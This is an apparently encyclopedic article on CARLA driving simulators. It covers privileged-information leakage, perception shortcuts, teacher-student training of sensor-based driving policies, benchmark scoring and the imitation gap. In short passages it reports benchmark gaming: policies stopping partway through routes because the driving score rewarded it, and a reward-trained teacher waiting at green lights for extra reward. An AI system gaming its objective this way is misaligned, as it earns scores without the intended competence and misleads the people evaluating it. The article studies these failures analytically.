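# Perception shortcuts and privileged-information leakage in simulated driving sensors

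## Driving simulators, their sensors and their ground truth

A driving simulator is a program that models a road, its traffic and one car's sensors, so that software can drive the car without putting anyone at risk. Researchers use simulators to train and test driving policies, which are learned functions that turn the car's inputs into a planned path, or directly into steering, throttle and brake. Because the simulator builds the whole scene, it holds an exact record of it, called the ground truth. A policy can come to rely on that record, or on the unnatural regularity of a simulated town, instead of perceiving what a real car would have to perceive. It may then score well in simulation for reasons that do not apply on a real road.

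Most of the academic work on this problem uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built it on the game engine Unreal Engine 4 and described it in *CARLA* (2017). They favored simulation partly because even one robotic car requires a lot of money and staff, and partly because some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. The first release had only two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road, and included 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models, 50 pedestrian models and 18 combinations of light and weather. Later versions have more towns, but a CARLA policy still learns from a finite stock of objects in scripted situations.

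### One moment, two records

CARLA runs as a server and a client. At each step, the server advances the simulation and sends sensor readings to the client, which returns steering, throttle and brake commands. At one such step, the car might be approaching a parked van with a pedestrian hidden behind it.

The renderer draws the camera image, which shows the side of the van and no pedestrian. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The simulator models it by ray casting, which follows a straight line from each laser until it meets a surface and records that point. In this scene, the rays end on the van. Radar returns fewer points, each with its speed relative to the sensor. A satellite positioning receiver (GNSS) supplies the car's location, and an inertial unit (IMU) supplies its acceleration, rotation and heading.

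In the same step, the server holds the pedestrian's exact position and bounding box, and the client can retrieve these along with the state of every traffic light. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists further outputs that no physical device produces, such as a camera that labels each pixel with the class of the object in it and a lidar that returns the identity of the object each ray hits. These pseudo-sensors are perfect, but they detect only what is in their line of sight, so they also miss the hidden pedestrian, whereas the server's object list includes objects that are out of sight.

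Researchers want the sensor readings because a real car has to drive from similar ones. The ground truth gives them an exact count of collisions and training labels that no one has to make by hand. It also lets them test a planner without perception. If the planner fails even with a perfect list of objects, perception errors are not the cause.

### How policies learn and how researchers test them

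In imitation learning, a network learns from recorded driving to predict the demonstrator's action from the sensor readings. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one on about 14 hours of human driving, with a front camera image and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection" as the input. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives without demonstrations and training makes actions that earn more reward more likely. The reward rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and with straying onto the sidewalk or the opposite lane. After about 12 days of simulated driving, the reinforcement learner finished 7% of the hardest trials in its training town, compared with 83% for the imitation learner.

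Much of the later work replaces the human demonstrator with a program that reads the ground truth. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gave this arrangement its usual name. The program is the teacher, and the sensor-based policy that copies it is the student.

The resulting policy can be tested in two ways. An open-loop test compares its predictions with an expert's on recorded data. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, so each action changes what the sensors pick up next and small errors can compound. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (Klingner, 2022) cites an earlier finding that offline measures correlate poorly with driving quality, which is a good reason to give closed-loop results more weight.

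### Benchmarks and the driving score

Five CARLA benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this literature.

- CoRL2017 is the test from the original CARLA paper: four tasks, from driving straight to full navigation in traffic, with 25 routes each. A trial succeeds if the car arrives in time. As Chen and colleagues point out, collisions and red-light violations do not count as failures.
- NoCrash has 25 routes under three densities of traffic. A collision above a set force fails the trial.
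- Longest6 is a set of 36 routes from the era of CARLA's first public leaderboard. Version 2 runs the same routes on the current software, without the newer and harder scenarios. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, put the average length at around 1.5 km, while Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, put it at about 2 km.
- Bench2Drive has 220 routes of roughly 150 m, five for each of 44 scenarios, in towns that the policies have met in training. Besides the driving score it reports a success rate, the share of routes finished without any infraction.
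- The Town13 validation routes are 20 drives averaging 12.4 km, each with around 100 scenarios. Under the recommended rules no training data may come from that town.

The driving score (DS) multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set the multipliers at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for a stop sign. Suppose a policy covers 8 km of a 10 km route, hits one car and runs one red light. Its penalty factor is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and its score is 80 × 0.42 = 33.6. Hitting a pedestrian as well would halve the score to 16.8. The success rate gives no partial credit, so a policy that finishes a Bench2Drive route but runs a single stop sign fails the route despite a DS of 80.

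On long routes this formula misbehaves. Infractions pile up with distance and each one multiplies the penalty, so driving on can cost more than it earns. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where the balance tips. Let L be the route length in kilometres, x the fraction driven and I the average penalty factor per kilometre. The expected score is then

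DS = 100 · x · I^(xL),

which peaks at x = −1/(L · ln I). With their own policy's values, L = 10.295 and I = 0.43, the best fraction is 0.115. The car should stop after 1.18 km. In practice they set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed the normalized driving score (NDS) as a remedy. It replaces the accumulated penalty with the penalty per kilometre, giving NDS = 100 · x · I. In the example above the car drove 8 km, so I is 0.42 to the power 1/8, or about 0.90, and the result is about 72. This alone would raise every score, so they also multiply each coefficient by 0.2. The coefficients become 0.12 for the car collision and 0.14 for the red light, and the same drive earns an NDS of 48. In their Town13 results for a policy trained on all towns, stopping early raised the DS from 0.96 to 5.10 but cut the NDS from 4.94 to 2.27.

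Since March 2025, version 2.1 of the official leaderboard has also added infraction penalties together instead of multiplying them. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is now 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients), where the coefficient is 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. The worked example would score 38.1 under this rule, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

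Small differences in DS may be due to chance. The *FAQ* for LEAD, the software of Nguyen and colleagues, gives the typical variation between runs of the same trained policy as 1 to 2 DS on Bench2Drive, 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2 and about 1 on Town13. Their best policy scored only 3.52 DS on Town13 when trained without that town, so one point there is a large share of the total.

### Shortcut, privileged information and leak

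Privileged information is any ground truth given to a policy or a teacher that the deployed car's sensors could not supply, so what counts as privileged depends on the car. The car's own speed is not privileged, because a speedometer measures it, but the exact speed of another car around the corner is. Maps can be partly privileged. CARLA's leaderboard has a separate track in which policies may load an exact road map. A real car can carry a map too, so the simulator's map is privileged only to the extent that it is more accurate or up to date than a real one.

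A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right, so it fails as a predictor when the feature and the reason no longer occur together. To show that a policy uses a shortcut, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed and observe what the policy does.

A fall in score on an unfamiliar test is much weaker evidence, because the cause can't be identified from the score alone. Nguyen and colleagues' policy reached an NDS of 14.65 on Town13 when its training data included that town and 4.04 when the data did not. The policy may have relied on memorised streets, or the training data may have been less varied without Town13. Gerstenecker and colleagues saw a similar fall, from 28.6 to 13.4, and noted that leaving out Town13 also made their training set less varied, since nearly 40% of their original data came from there.

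A leak is a path by which privileged information shapes a policy that is supposed to drive from sensors alone. PlanT 2.0, a planner by Gerstenecker and colleagues, uses ground-truth objects, but this is not a leak because they are its declared input and nobody presents it as a sensor-based driver. A leak can also be harmless. Chen and colleagues' student learned from a teacher with a perfect map, then drove from a single camera and completed every task in CoRL2017. CARLA's rules ban submissions that use ground truth, with exclusion as the penalty, yet Zimmerlin and colleagues placed second in the sensors track of the 2024 challenge with a student trained on a privileged teacher's driving. In practice, the ban covers only what a policy reads while it drives, so privileged information can still shape the policy during training.

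### Failures that resemble shortcuts

Ordinary overfitting means that a policy has fitted the particulars of its training examples and does worse on fresh examples from the same source. A shortcut, by contrast, still works on fresh examples, and held-out routes will not expose it if they contain the same misleading regularity. Gerstenecker and colleagues class one failure of PlanT 2.0 as overfitting. It planned a good path round a construction site from the usual distance, but when they moved the car closer, it planned nearly the same gentle lane change and would have hit the obstacle. The teacher had always changed lanes in much the same way, and the planner had memorised the curve. This case does not separate overfitting cleanly from shortcuts, because moving the car closer also took it outside the training data.

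Sometimes the sensors do not capture the information a policy needs. Zimmerlin and colleagues' policy failed to yield to emergency vehicles coming from behind, where it had lidar but no camera, and a lidar outline does not distinguish an ambulance from a van. No change in training would fix that, but a rear camera might. They contrast this with a policy that swerved round a construction site and then stayed in the oncoming lane once the traffic cones had left the camera image, even though the lidar still registered them.

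 In that case the information had reached the car, and the policy did not use it.

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective without the intended competence. Early stopping is a pure example. The CARLA team announced version 2.1 because entrants had found that stopping partway through a route scored higher than finishing it. This trick doesn't involve perception, and in Zimmerlin and colleagues' entry the developers wrote the stopping rule themselves.

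A perception shortcut also counts as specification gaming when the stated objective rewards it, so whether the label applies depends on the objective. On a benchmark where the misleading cue always holds, the shortcut earns points meant for perception. If the cue fails during the test and the car crashes, the policy still used a shortcut, but it did not game the driving score. It may well have gamed its training objective, which in imitation learning rewards only matching the teacher's actions.

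### Four routes into a policy

Regularities that exist only in the simulator can reach a policy in four ways.

1. **Direct input.** The policy reads ground truth as it drives. PlanT 2.0 receives a box and a speed for each nearby road user, and the boxes are never late, missing or half a metre off.
2. **A teacher's labels.** The student reads only sensors, but it copies decisions that rested on hidden facts. PDM-Lite, the rule-based teacher behind much recent CARLA work, by default slows for a pedestrian about to step out even while a parked vehicle blocks the view, as Zimmerlin and colleagues show. The student's training set then pairs an image of a parked vehicle with the action "slow down".
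3. **Navigation signals.** The benchmark supplies exact route coordinates, called target points, as guidance. CARLA warns entrants not to rely on them as the main way to navigate. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless found policies steering hard at a target point in the next lane, regardless of the traffic there.
4. **Sensor output that is too clean or too uniform.** CARLA's default noise is zero for GNSS, for the IMU and for lidar distances, although users can raise it. A GNSS reading without noise is the car's exact position, which makes it ground truth under another name. The lidar does discard 45% of its points at random by default, so it is not pristine, but each sweep captures a frozen world. Repeated vehicle models and layouts belong here too. They involve no privileged information, and a policy can learn a shortcut from them without any leak.

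### A hard case: braking for the van

Suppose pedestrians in some simulator always emerge from behind one model of van, and a policy trained there brakes whenever that van appears. The van is in plain view, so the policy's input contains no privileged information. A careful human also slows down beside a large parked vehicle.

Whether this is a shortcut depends on what the policy brakes for. A parked van is a reason for caution because it blocks the view of the pavement. A policy that slows for anything that could hide a person, by an amount that suits the risk, has learned to respond to a real hazard. If it brakes for this van but drives at full speed past a delivery truck that hides just as much, it is responding to the model of van instead. An experimenter can test this by swapping the van for another vehicle of the same size, or by parking it where nobody could step out from behind it.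 Testing on new streets with the same van would not reveal the shortcut, so this is not ordinary overfitting. Better sensors would not help either, because the camera already captures the van clearly.

The training determines whether there was also a leak. If a teacher braked because the object list contained the hidden pedestrian, privileged information reached the student through the labels. A reinforcement learner that discovered the pattern by hitting pedestrians would have the same habit without that leak, only because the scenes were uniform. In both cases, the policy would be gaming any benchmark that keeps the pedestrians behind the van, because the habit would raise its score.

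Gerstenecker and colleagues report the nearest measured case. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car, and PlanT 2.0 planned to slow down before the parked car had moved. When they shifted the policy's car to within 6 metres of the parked car, the planner switched to driving on at 36 km/h, which led to a collision. They point to the row of parked cars as the cue, since it is unique to that scenario and so recognisable in advance. They measured the planned speeds, but the row's role is still an inference because they moved the policy's car and left the row unchanged.

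## Training a sensor-based driver from a teacher that sees everything

When a teacher's labels pass ground truth to a sensor-based policy, this is usually intentional. The practice is older than the name "learning by cheating". *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a camera-based policy that copied an automated driver that knew the exact map and the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. Chen and colleagues also started from such a driver, CARLA's hand-written autopilot, but they added an intermediate neural network. This network takes ground truth as input, learns from the autopilot, and then becomes the teacher of the camera-based student.

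This looks odd at first. If imitation from camera images is hard, it isn't obvious why imitating twice should be easier.

### Imitating twice

The autopilot first drove for about four hours in one CARLA town, which gave Chen and colleagues 157,000 frames. For each frame they stored the camera image, the car's speed and position, the navigation command (follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight) and a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, which is a top-down grid around the car. The map had seven channels of zeros and ones: road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians, and one each for green, yellow and red lights. Each cell covered 20 cm, and the teacher received a part of the map that extended about 38 m ahead.

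In the first stage the teacher learns to predict waypoints, the positions that the car should reach over the next few time steps. The correct answers are the places where the autopilot's car actually went. Training minimises

teacher loss = E ‖ w − f\*(M, v, c) ‖₁

Here M is the map, v the speed, c the command, w the autopilot's later positions relative to the car, and f\* the teacher. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, and E means the average over the training frames.

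The autopilot drives almost perfectly, so its recordings contain hardly any examples of a car recovering from a mistake. Chen and colleagues created such examples by rotating the map up to 5 degrees and shifting it up to a metre sideways, then moving the waypoints to match. In some of the teacher's training examples, therefore, the car might point at the sidewalk while the correct path leads back to the lane.

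In the second stage the student receives one forward-facing camera image, I, and the speed. It marks its waypoints in the image, and a fixed geometric formula, P, projects them onto the ground. Training minimises

student loss = E ‖ P(f(I, v, c)) − f\*(M, v, c) ‖₁

where f is the student. Suppose the teacher puts a waypoint 6.0 m ahead and 0.5 m to the left, and the student puts it 5.0 m ahead and 0.2 m to the left. That waypoint adds 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 to the loss.

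In the second formula, the student's target is what the teacher computes from the map, not the autopilot's path w. The teacher can compute this target anywhere, including places the autopilot never went. Chen and colleagues used this ability in two ways.

Chen and colleagues let the student drive during training so that it could learn to correct small errors before they compounded. The teacher supplied the right waypoints for each state the student reached, and those states were added to the training data. This procedure is called DAgger, and researchers call such training "on-policy" because the data come from the policy's own driving. Chen and colleagues found that it worked equally well without prior training on recorded trajectories, but more slowly.

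The other was to train every command at once. Both networks have a separate output branch for each of the four commands. A recording of a left turn shows only what to do when turning left, but the teacher produces outputs for all four commands from the same spot, so each image can train all four branches of the student. Chen and colleagues call this "white-box" supervision because it requires access to the teacher's internals.

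A simple feedback controller turns waypoints into steering, throttle and brake. The spacing of the waypoints sets the target speed, and the car brakes when that speed falls below 2 km/h. To stop the car, the teacher therefore places its waypoints almost on top of each other.

### What each step added

Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on the CoRL2017 navigation task, in a town and weather that were not in the student's training data.

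| How the student learned | On-policy states | All commands at once | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the autopilot | no | no | 20% |
| From the teacher | no | no | 16% |
| From the teacher | yes | no | 64% |
| From the teacher | no | yes | 96% |
| From the teacher | yes | yes | 100% |

Adding an intermediate teacher did not help by itself. The success rate went from 20% to 16%, a difference of one route on a task with 25. On-policy training added 48 points and all-command supervision added 80. Together they added only 84, so their effects overlap heavily, plausibly because both make up for the narrow range of driving in the autopilot's recordings.

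The 20% also understates what direct imitation can do. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to their training recordings, which contained no noise. Earlier work had pushed the demonstrator off course during recording and trained on its corrections. CILRS, the direct-imitation policy from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, used this technique and completed 92% of the same routes. The two-stage method's advantage over CILRS was thus 8 points on this task. The gap was much larger in the densest NoCrash traffic, where the student completed 89% of routes and CILRS 38% in a new town with familiar weather. The two policies differ in more than their teachers, however, so not all of that gap is due to the two-stage method.

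### Learning to see and learning to act

Chen and colleagues attribute their result to splitting a hard learning problem into two easier ones. A network trained directly on images and actions must learn both what matters in an image and how to act on it from the same signal. The teacher is given a perfect map, so it only has to learn to drive. The student then gets plentiful, consistent driving supervision from the teacher, so it mainly has to learn perception.

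This method assumes that acting is fairly easy once perception is solved, which was roughly true of light traffic in early CARLA. But in version 0.9.6, with its new pedestrian behavior, the teacher completed only 46% of NoCrash's dense-traffic routes in the new town despite its perfect map, while the student completed 51% and the autopilot 60%. Better perception would not have helped the student much there, because it already drove about as well as its teacher.

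Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar (2023) challenged the premise further in *Coaching a Teachable Student*. They trained a teacher on the kind of map that Chen and colleagues had used and tested it on Longest6, where it scored 24 DS, compared with 72 for a rule-based driver. The teacher's score rose as they added channels to the map. It reached 53 with the past positions of other road users and the car's own intended route, 66 with forecasts of where others would go, and 73 with a channel marking objects that the car would hit on its current course.

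The biggest improvement came from adding information that the original map lacked. A single snapshot contains no speeds, for example, so "perfect perception" was an overstatement. The later channels instead contain calculations about danger, made in advance with a simple model of vehicle motion. Choosing actions was therefore still hard to learn from the map alone, and part of the solution was to precompute some of what the network would otherwise have had to work out.

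In the ablation, two stages without the extra supervision did no better than one, which is evidence against the premise that the separation itself makes learning easier. Complete separation, with one network predicting the map and another planning on it, did markedly worse than the two-stage student in Chen and colleagues' own tests. The better explanation for their success is that the teacher made varied labels easy to get. The teacher doesn't have to be a neural network, because a rule-based autopilot can also supply on-policy labels.

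The argument also assumes that the camera shows whatever the teacher acted on. When it doesn't, the student loses performance that no amount of training can recover. This loss is called the imitation gap.

### Teachers that learn from reward

A teacher trained by imitation is limited by the driver it copies. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit with Roach, a teacher that learns from reward and needs no demonstrations. Roach takes a bird's-eye-view map that includes the intended route and several past positions of each vehicle and pedestrian, and outputs a probability distribution over steering and acceleration.

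The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps and discards most of its experience after each round. Plain PPO produced a policy that stood still. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues added a term to the loss that depended on how each attempt ended. If the car collided or ran a red light, the term pushed its last 100 actions towards slowing down. If the car was blocked, the term pushed them towards accelerating. With this term and a better-behaved action distribution, Roach needed 10 million simulator steps, which took at most about a week on one machine.

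In dense traffic in a new town and new weather, Roach completed 83% of routes and the researchers' improved autopilot completed 81%, but Roach's driving score was 90 and the autopilot's was 70. The autopilot was so cautious at junctions that it often missed the green light and then ran the red one.

Because Roach is a neural network, it can pass on more than a single action per frame. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues measured what this was worth to a student with one camera, trained on-policy throughout:

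- Copying the autopilot's actions gave the student 43 DS.
- Copying Roach's actions gave 66.
- Copying Roach's whole action distribution, which also conveys how strongly it prefers one action to another, gave 79.
- Matching Roach's internal features as well, with the navigation command as an additional input, gave 88. Roach itself scored 96.

The first gain is partly accidental, because that version of CARLA rendered puddles incorrectly and their reflections repeatedly made the autopilot's student stop.

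Feature matching helped only when the student had the information needed to reproduce the features, a condition that matters for leaks in general. Roach's features encode the intended route, because the route is on its map. A student that received only an image and its speed had no way to determine where to turn, and forcing its features to match made it worse. Once it also received the command, feature matching produced the best student.

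A teacher trained on reward can also learn bad habits from it. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) retrained Roach on newer CARLA software and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Roach's reward function rewards the car for standing still at a red light, and lights in CARLA are red most of the time, so a policy that waits through the short green phase gets more reward when the light turns red again. Many training runs eventually stopped doing this, but even then the final policy approached green lights unusually slowly. A student trained to copy that policy would be taught that the slow approach is correct driving.

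### PDM-Lite and the return to rules

CARLA's second leaderboard added almost forty scenarios, such as construction sites that force the car into the oncoming lane, and the older teachers could not solve them. The most widely used replacement is PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver. As Zimmerlin and colleagues describe it, PDM-Lite works in six stages:

1. It plans a dense path along the route, and shifts part of the path sideways where a scenario will require leaving the lane.
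2. It forecasts the movement of other road users for two seconds, on the assumption that they hold their current controls.
3. It picks the road user to follow, and a standard car-following formula proposes a target speed.
4. It simulates its own car driving at that speed.
5. If the simulated car would overlap another vehicle, it sets the target speed to zero.
6. It converts the path and the speed into steering, throttle and brake.

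According to *DriveLM* (2023), PDM-Lite's path comes from the town's exact map, and its forecasts start from exact positions. Jaeger and colleagues point out that PDM-Lite also reads the type and parameters of the upcoming scenario from the benchmark software, and has special rules for some scenarios. No perception system could supply this advance information, which also goes beyond the view around corners that a BEV map gives a teacher.

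Such a teacher has no internal features to pass on to a student. *PlanRL* (2026) counts this as a drawback of rule-based teachers in general, because their students can learn only from explicit actions. Even so, Zimmerlin and colleagues reached 84.21 DS on Bench2Drive with TransFuser++, a camera and lidar policy trained on PDM-Lite's driving. The best earlier policy in their comparison scored 64.22, and they believe the stronger teacher explains part of the gain.

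They also did not use on-policy training. In *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, Zimmerlin (2024) explains that he left it out to keep the training simple and instead altered the recorded sensor data so that the student would see itself slightly off course. Chen and colleagues had queried a teacher while the student drove, and later researchers could apparently get at least some of the same benefit by other means.

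### Why reinforcement learning on images costs so much

The original CARLA paper reported poor results from the simpler approach of training a camera-based policy from reward, without a teacher, for 12 days of simulated driving. A later attempt, MaRLn, used five times as many training steps as Roach. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that MaRLn took about 50 million steps and 57 days to train, and still lagged far behind imitation learning.

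The main difficulty is that the reward is a single number, while a camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to driving. The network has to use that reward to learn that a few red pixels matter and the color of the buildings does not. A BEV map contains only what someone has already selected as relevant, and it looks the same in rain and at sunset.

Rewards can also change abruptly between nearly identical images, such as neighboring frames just before and after a crash. Yang and colleagues tested how predicting rewards from images affected their camera-based system on a development set of ten routes. The system achieved a driving score of 83.5 without having to predict rewards. The score fell to 46.6 with reward prediction, and to 34.5 when the system also had to predict whether the drive would continue.

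Resetting the simulator also adds time to every additional attempt, whatever the policy's input. *Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that each reset of CARLA took more than 40 seconds.

Li and colleagues moved most of the practice out of CARLA. Think2Drive learns a world model, a network that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, the reward and whether the drive ends. The policy then practises on these predictions, 15 steps at a time, with many drives in parallel. Partway through training, they reset the policy but kept the world model, because the policy tended to get stuck in habits that worked only in easy scenarios. Training took three days on one graphics processor.

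Think2Drive depends on privileged input in the form of bird's-eye-view maps, whose changes from one moment to the next are comparatively easy to predict. On Li and colleagues' own 390 short test routes, it achieved a driving score of 83.8, compared with 57.5 for a version of Roach trained on the same scenarios.

Think2Drive's performance outside that setting is less certain. Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description, and their reconstruction scored about 7 DS on Longest6 v2, compared with 64 for their own planner. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that the original model is not public, so nobody outside the group that built it can easily tell whether Think2Drive transfers badly or the reconstruction missed something.

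Think2Drive's skill was also hard to transfer to a sensor-based student. Li and colleagues trained TCP, an established camera-based student, on 200,000 recorded frames of Think2Drive's driving. TCP achieved a driving score of 36.4 on the routes where Think2Drive scored 83.8. They attribute the gap to both the difficulty of perception and the imitation process, but the experiment does not separate the two.

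### Passing on more than actions

If the teacher's actions carry too little information, the student might learn from the teacher's internal representation instead. This is difficult because features extracted from a camera image follow the image's perspective, while the teacher's features lie on a top-down grid, so there is no natural way to compare them cell by cell.

Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar gave their student an alignment module for this purpose. For each cell of the top-down grid, the module calculates where that patch of ground would appear in the camera image and gathers features around that point. The rest of the student resembles the teacher, and three of its layers learn to match the teacher's corresponding layers. The student also learns the teacher's waypoints for all commands, as in *Learning by cheating*.

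They added a form of coaching. When the student does badly on an example, its target becomes a blend:

target = λ · (student's own output) + (1 − λ) · (teacher's output)

The weight λ shrinks to zero over the course of training, so hard examples start out gentle and end up at full difficulty.

With the alignment module but no feature matching, the student scored 44.1 DS on Longest6. Feature matching raised this to 49.7. Giving the teacher the forecast and danger channels described above raised the student's score to 55.6, about as large a gain as feature matching had produced, and coaching raised it to 58.4. The teacher itself scored 73.3. Without the alignment module, feature matching added only about one point, which supports the diagnosis that mismatched geometry had limited its benefit.

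Raw2Drive uses a privileged world model to train another that receives only camera images and inertial readings. Yang and colleagues first train the privileged model and a policy on BEV maps, much as in Think2Drive. They then train the second model to match the first model's internal state at every step of a predicted drive. World models of this type sample randomly at each step, and independent samples would make the two models' predictions drift apart, so both use the same sample.

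The camera-based policy then trains inside the second world model, starting from the privileged policy's weights. Reward prediction from images had failed badly, so the privileged model runs in parallel on the same actions and supplies the rewards.

Without the alignment, the system scored zero on the ten development routes. Aligning only the encoded observations gave 36.4 DS, and aligning all three parts of the internal state gave 83.5. The whole process took the equivalent of 64 days of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

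### The distance between teacher and student

Yang, Gerstenecker, Zimmerlin and their colleagues report Bench2Drive results for these systems. DriveAdapter, included for comparison, is a camera-based student that copies Think2Drive's features as well as its driving.

| Policy | Input while driving | Source of its skill | DS | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | ground truth | hand-written rules | 97.02 | 92.27% |
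| Think2Drive | ground truth | reward | 91.85 | 85.41% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | PDM-Lite's driving | 84.21 | 67.27% |
| Raw2Drive | cameras and inertial unit | reward, with a privileged world model as guide | 71.36 | 50.24% |
| DriveAdapter | cameras | Think2Drive's driving and features | 64.22 | 33.08% |

Raw2Drive trails Think2Drive by about 20 points of DS and 35 points of success rate, although the two share most of their training method. Much of this deficit must come from how Raw2Drive learns or which sensors it has, rather than from the lack of ground truth itself, because other sensor-based policies do better. TransFuser++ scores 13 points more than Raw2Drive, and the Bench2Drive leaderboard lists AlignDrive at 89.07 DS, which nearly closes the gap to Think2Drive.

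Raw2Drive trails Think2Drive by more on merging and giving way than on obeying traffic signs. Its success rate is 62% against Think2Drive's 88% on scenarios that test obedience to traffic signs, 43% against 81% on merging, and 50% against 90% on giving way. Merging and giving way depend on judging other vehicles' positions and speeds, which Think2Drive can take from a sequence of exact maps but Raw2Drive has to estimate from images.

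### In what sense the student does not cheat

Chen and colleagues write that their student "does not have access to any privileged information and does not cheat". This is true of the finished policy, whose output depends only on the image, the speed and the command. Deleting the simulator's map during the test would not change how the student drives.

During training, though, the student's loss depends on the map M, because every target is a function of M. The student's weights are fitted to reproduce, from camera images, the decisions the teacher made from the map. This is usually harmless, because the camera shows the same road and cars. It matters when the map and the image differ, as with the pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

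Later methods pass privileged information to the sensor-based driver in more ways during training. The student models in Roach and in Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar also learn from features computed from ground truth, and Raw2Drive's policy learns from rewards that a privileged model assigns. None of them takes privileged information as input at test time.

Zimmerlin and colleagues reduced students' pedestrian collisions by changing only the training labels. They adjusted the teacher, PDM-Lite, to brake later and more sharply for pedestrians, at a point where the camera could see them clearly. The teacher's pedestrian collision rate did not change, but students trained on the adjusted driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians as before. The sharper braking may have helped by itself, since it gives the student a more distinct signal to copy, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of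 hidden information.

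## What the student learns when the teacher uses hidden information

When a teacher acts on something the student's sensors did not register, a short derivation from the training loss shows what the student learns instead.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) coined the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy a student learns by imitating the teacher. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) measures the gap as the teacher's score minus the student's. A gap can exist under the first definition but not the second, because a student may act differently from its teacher and still score just as well.

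### Averaging over hidden states

Let s be the full state of the simulator, including any pedestrian behind a van, and let o be what the student's sensors supply in that state. Many different states produce the same o. The teacher takes action a with probability π_T(a | s), and the student with probability π_S(a | o). Training by likelihood pushes the student to give high probability to the teacher's actions, which means minimising the cross-entropy

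loss = − E [ Σₐ π_T(a | s) · log π_S(a | o) ]

Now take only the training frames that share one particular o. The student's output is identical in all of them, so the loss depends on the teacher only through its average over those frames:

π̄(a | o) = E [ π_T(a | s) | o ]

On these frames the loss equals H(π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ π_S). Here π_S is the student's policy, and π̄ is the teacher's action distribution averaged over every hidden state consistent with the student's observation, weighted by how often each state occurs in the training data. The entropy H(π̄) measures how spread out π̄ is, and the student cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far π_S is from π̄ and is zero only when they are equal, so the student minimizes the loss by learning π̄. Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging.

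The result assumes that the network can represent any function of o and that training finds the minimum, so it describes the best that imitation can do. The observation o may include earlier frames. A longer memory or an extra sensor helps by reducing the number of states that look the same to the student.

According to Mammadov and colleagues, the gap is zero if the teacher's action probabilities are the same in any two states that give the student the same observation. In symbols, π_T(· | s₁) = π_T(· | s₂) whenever s₁ and s₂ produce the same o. The teacher can still use privileged information, such as the exact distance to a car in plain view, as long as the student can work out the right action from its own sensors. If the condition fails in states that actually occur, no student can match the teacher in all of them.

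### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Many students output a number, such as a speed or a coordinate, and train on the size of the error. For squared error and an output y,

E [ (a − y)² | o ] = Var(a | o) + ( E[a | o] − y )²

For squared error, the best output is the mean of the teacher's actions given o, because the variance does not depend on y. For absolute error, the slope of the expected loss is P(a < y | o) − P(a > y | o). The slope crosses zero at the median, where half of the teacher's actions lie on each side, so the median is the best output.

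Suppose a car repeatedly passes a parked van, and on 10% of passes a pedestrian stands hidden behind it. The teacher reads the object list, so it sets a target speed of zero when the pedestrian is there and 8 m/s otherwise. The student's image is the same every time. A careful driver without the object list might slow to 4 m/s on every pass.

| Training loss | Student of the all-seeing teacher | Student of the careful driver |
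|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over a set of speeds | 10% stop, 90% 8 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Squared error | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Absolute error | 8 m/s | 4 m/s |

The cross-entropy student learns how often to stop but not when. If it samples its action once per pass, it stops for a real pedestrian on 1% of passes, stops when no pedestrian is there on 9%, and drives on at 8 m/s towards a hidden pedestrian on another 9%. If it always takes the most probable action, it never stops.

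The squared-error student drives at a speed the teacher never chose and gains little from it. With braking at 6 m/s² and no reaction delay, a car needs 5.3 m to stop from 8 m/s and 4.3 m from 7.2 m/s, but only 1.3 m from the careful driver's 4 m/s. The absolute-error student ignores the hazard completely, and would do so unless pedestrians were present on more than half of the passes.

This happens even when training works correctly. Copying the all-seeing teacher penalises the sensible speed of 4 m/s, where the expected squared error is 16, compared with 5.76 at 7.2 m/s. The teacher has no reason to slow to 4 m/s either, because it already knows whether anyone is there and slowing would only add 2.5 seconds to each pass over a 20 m stretch.

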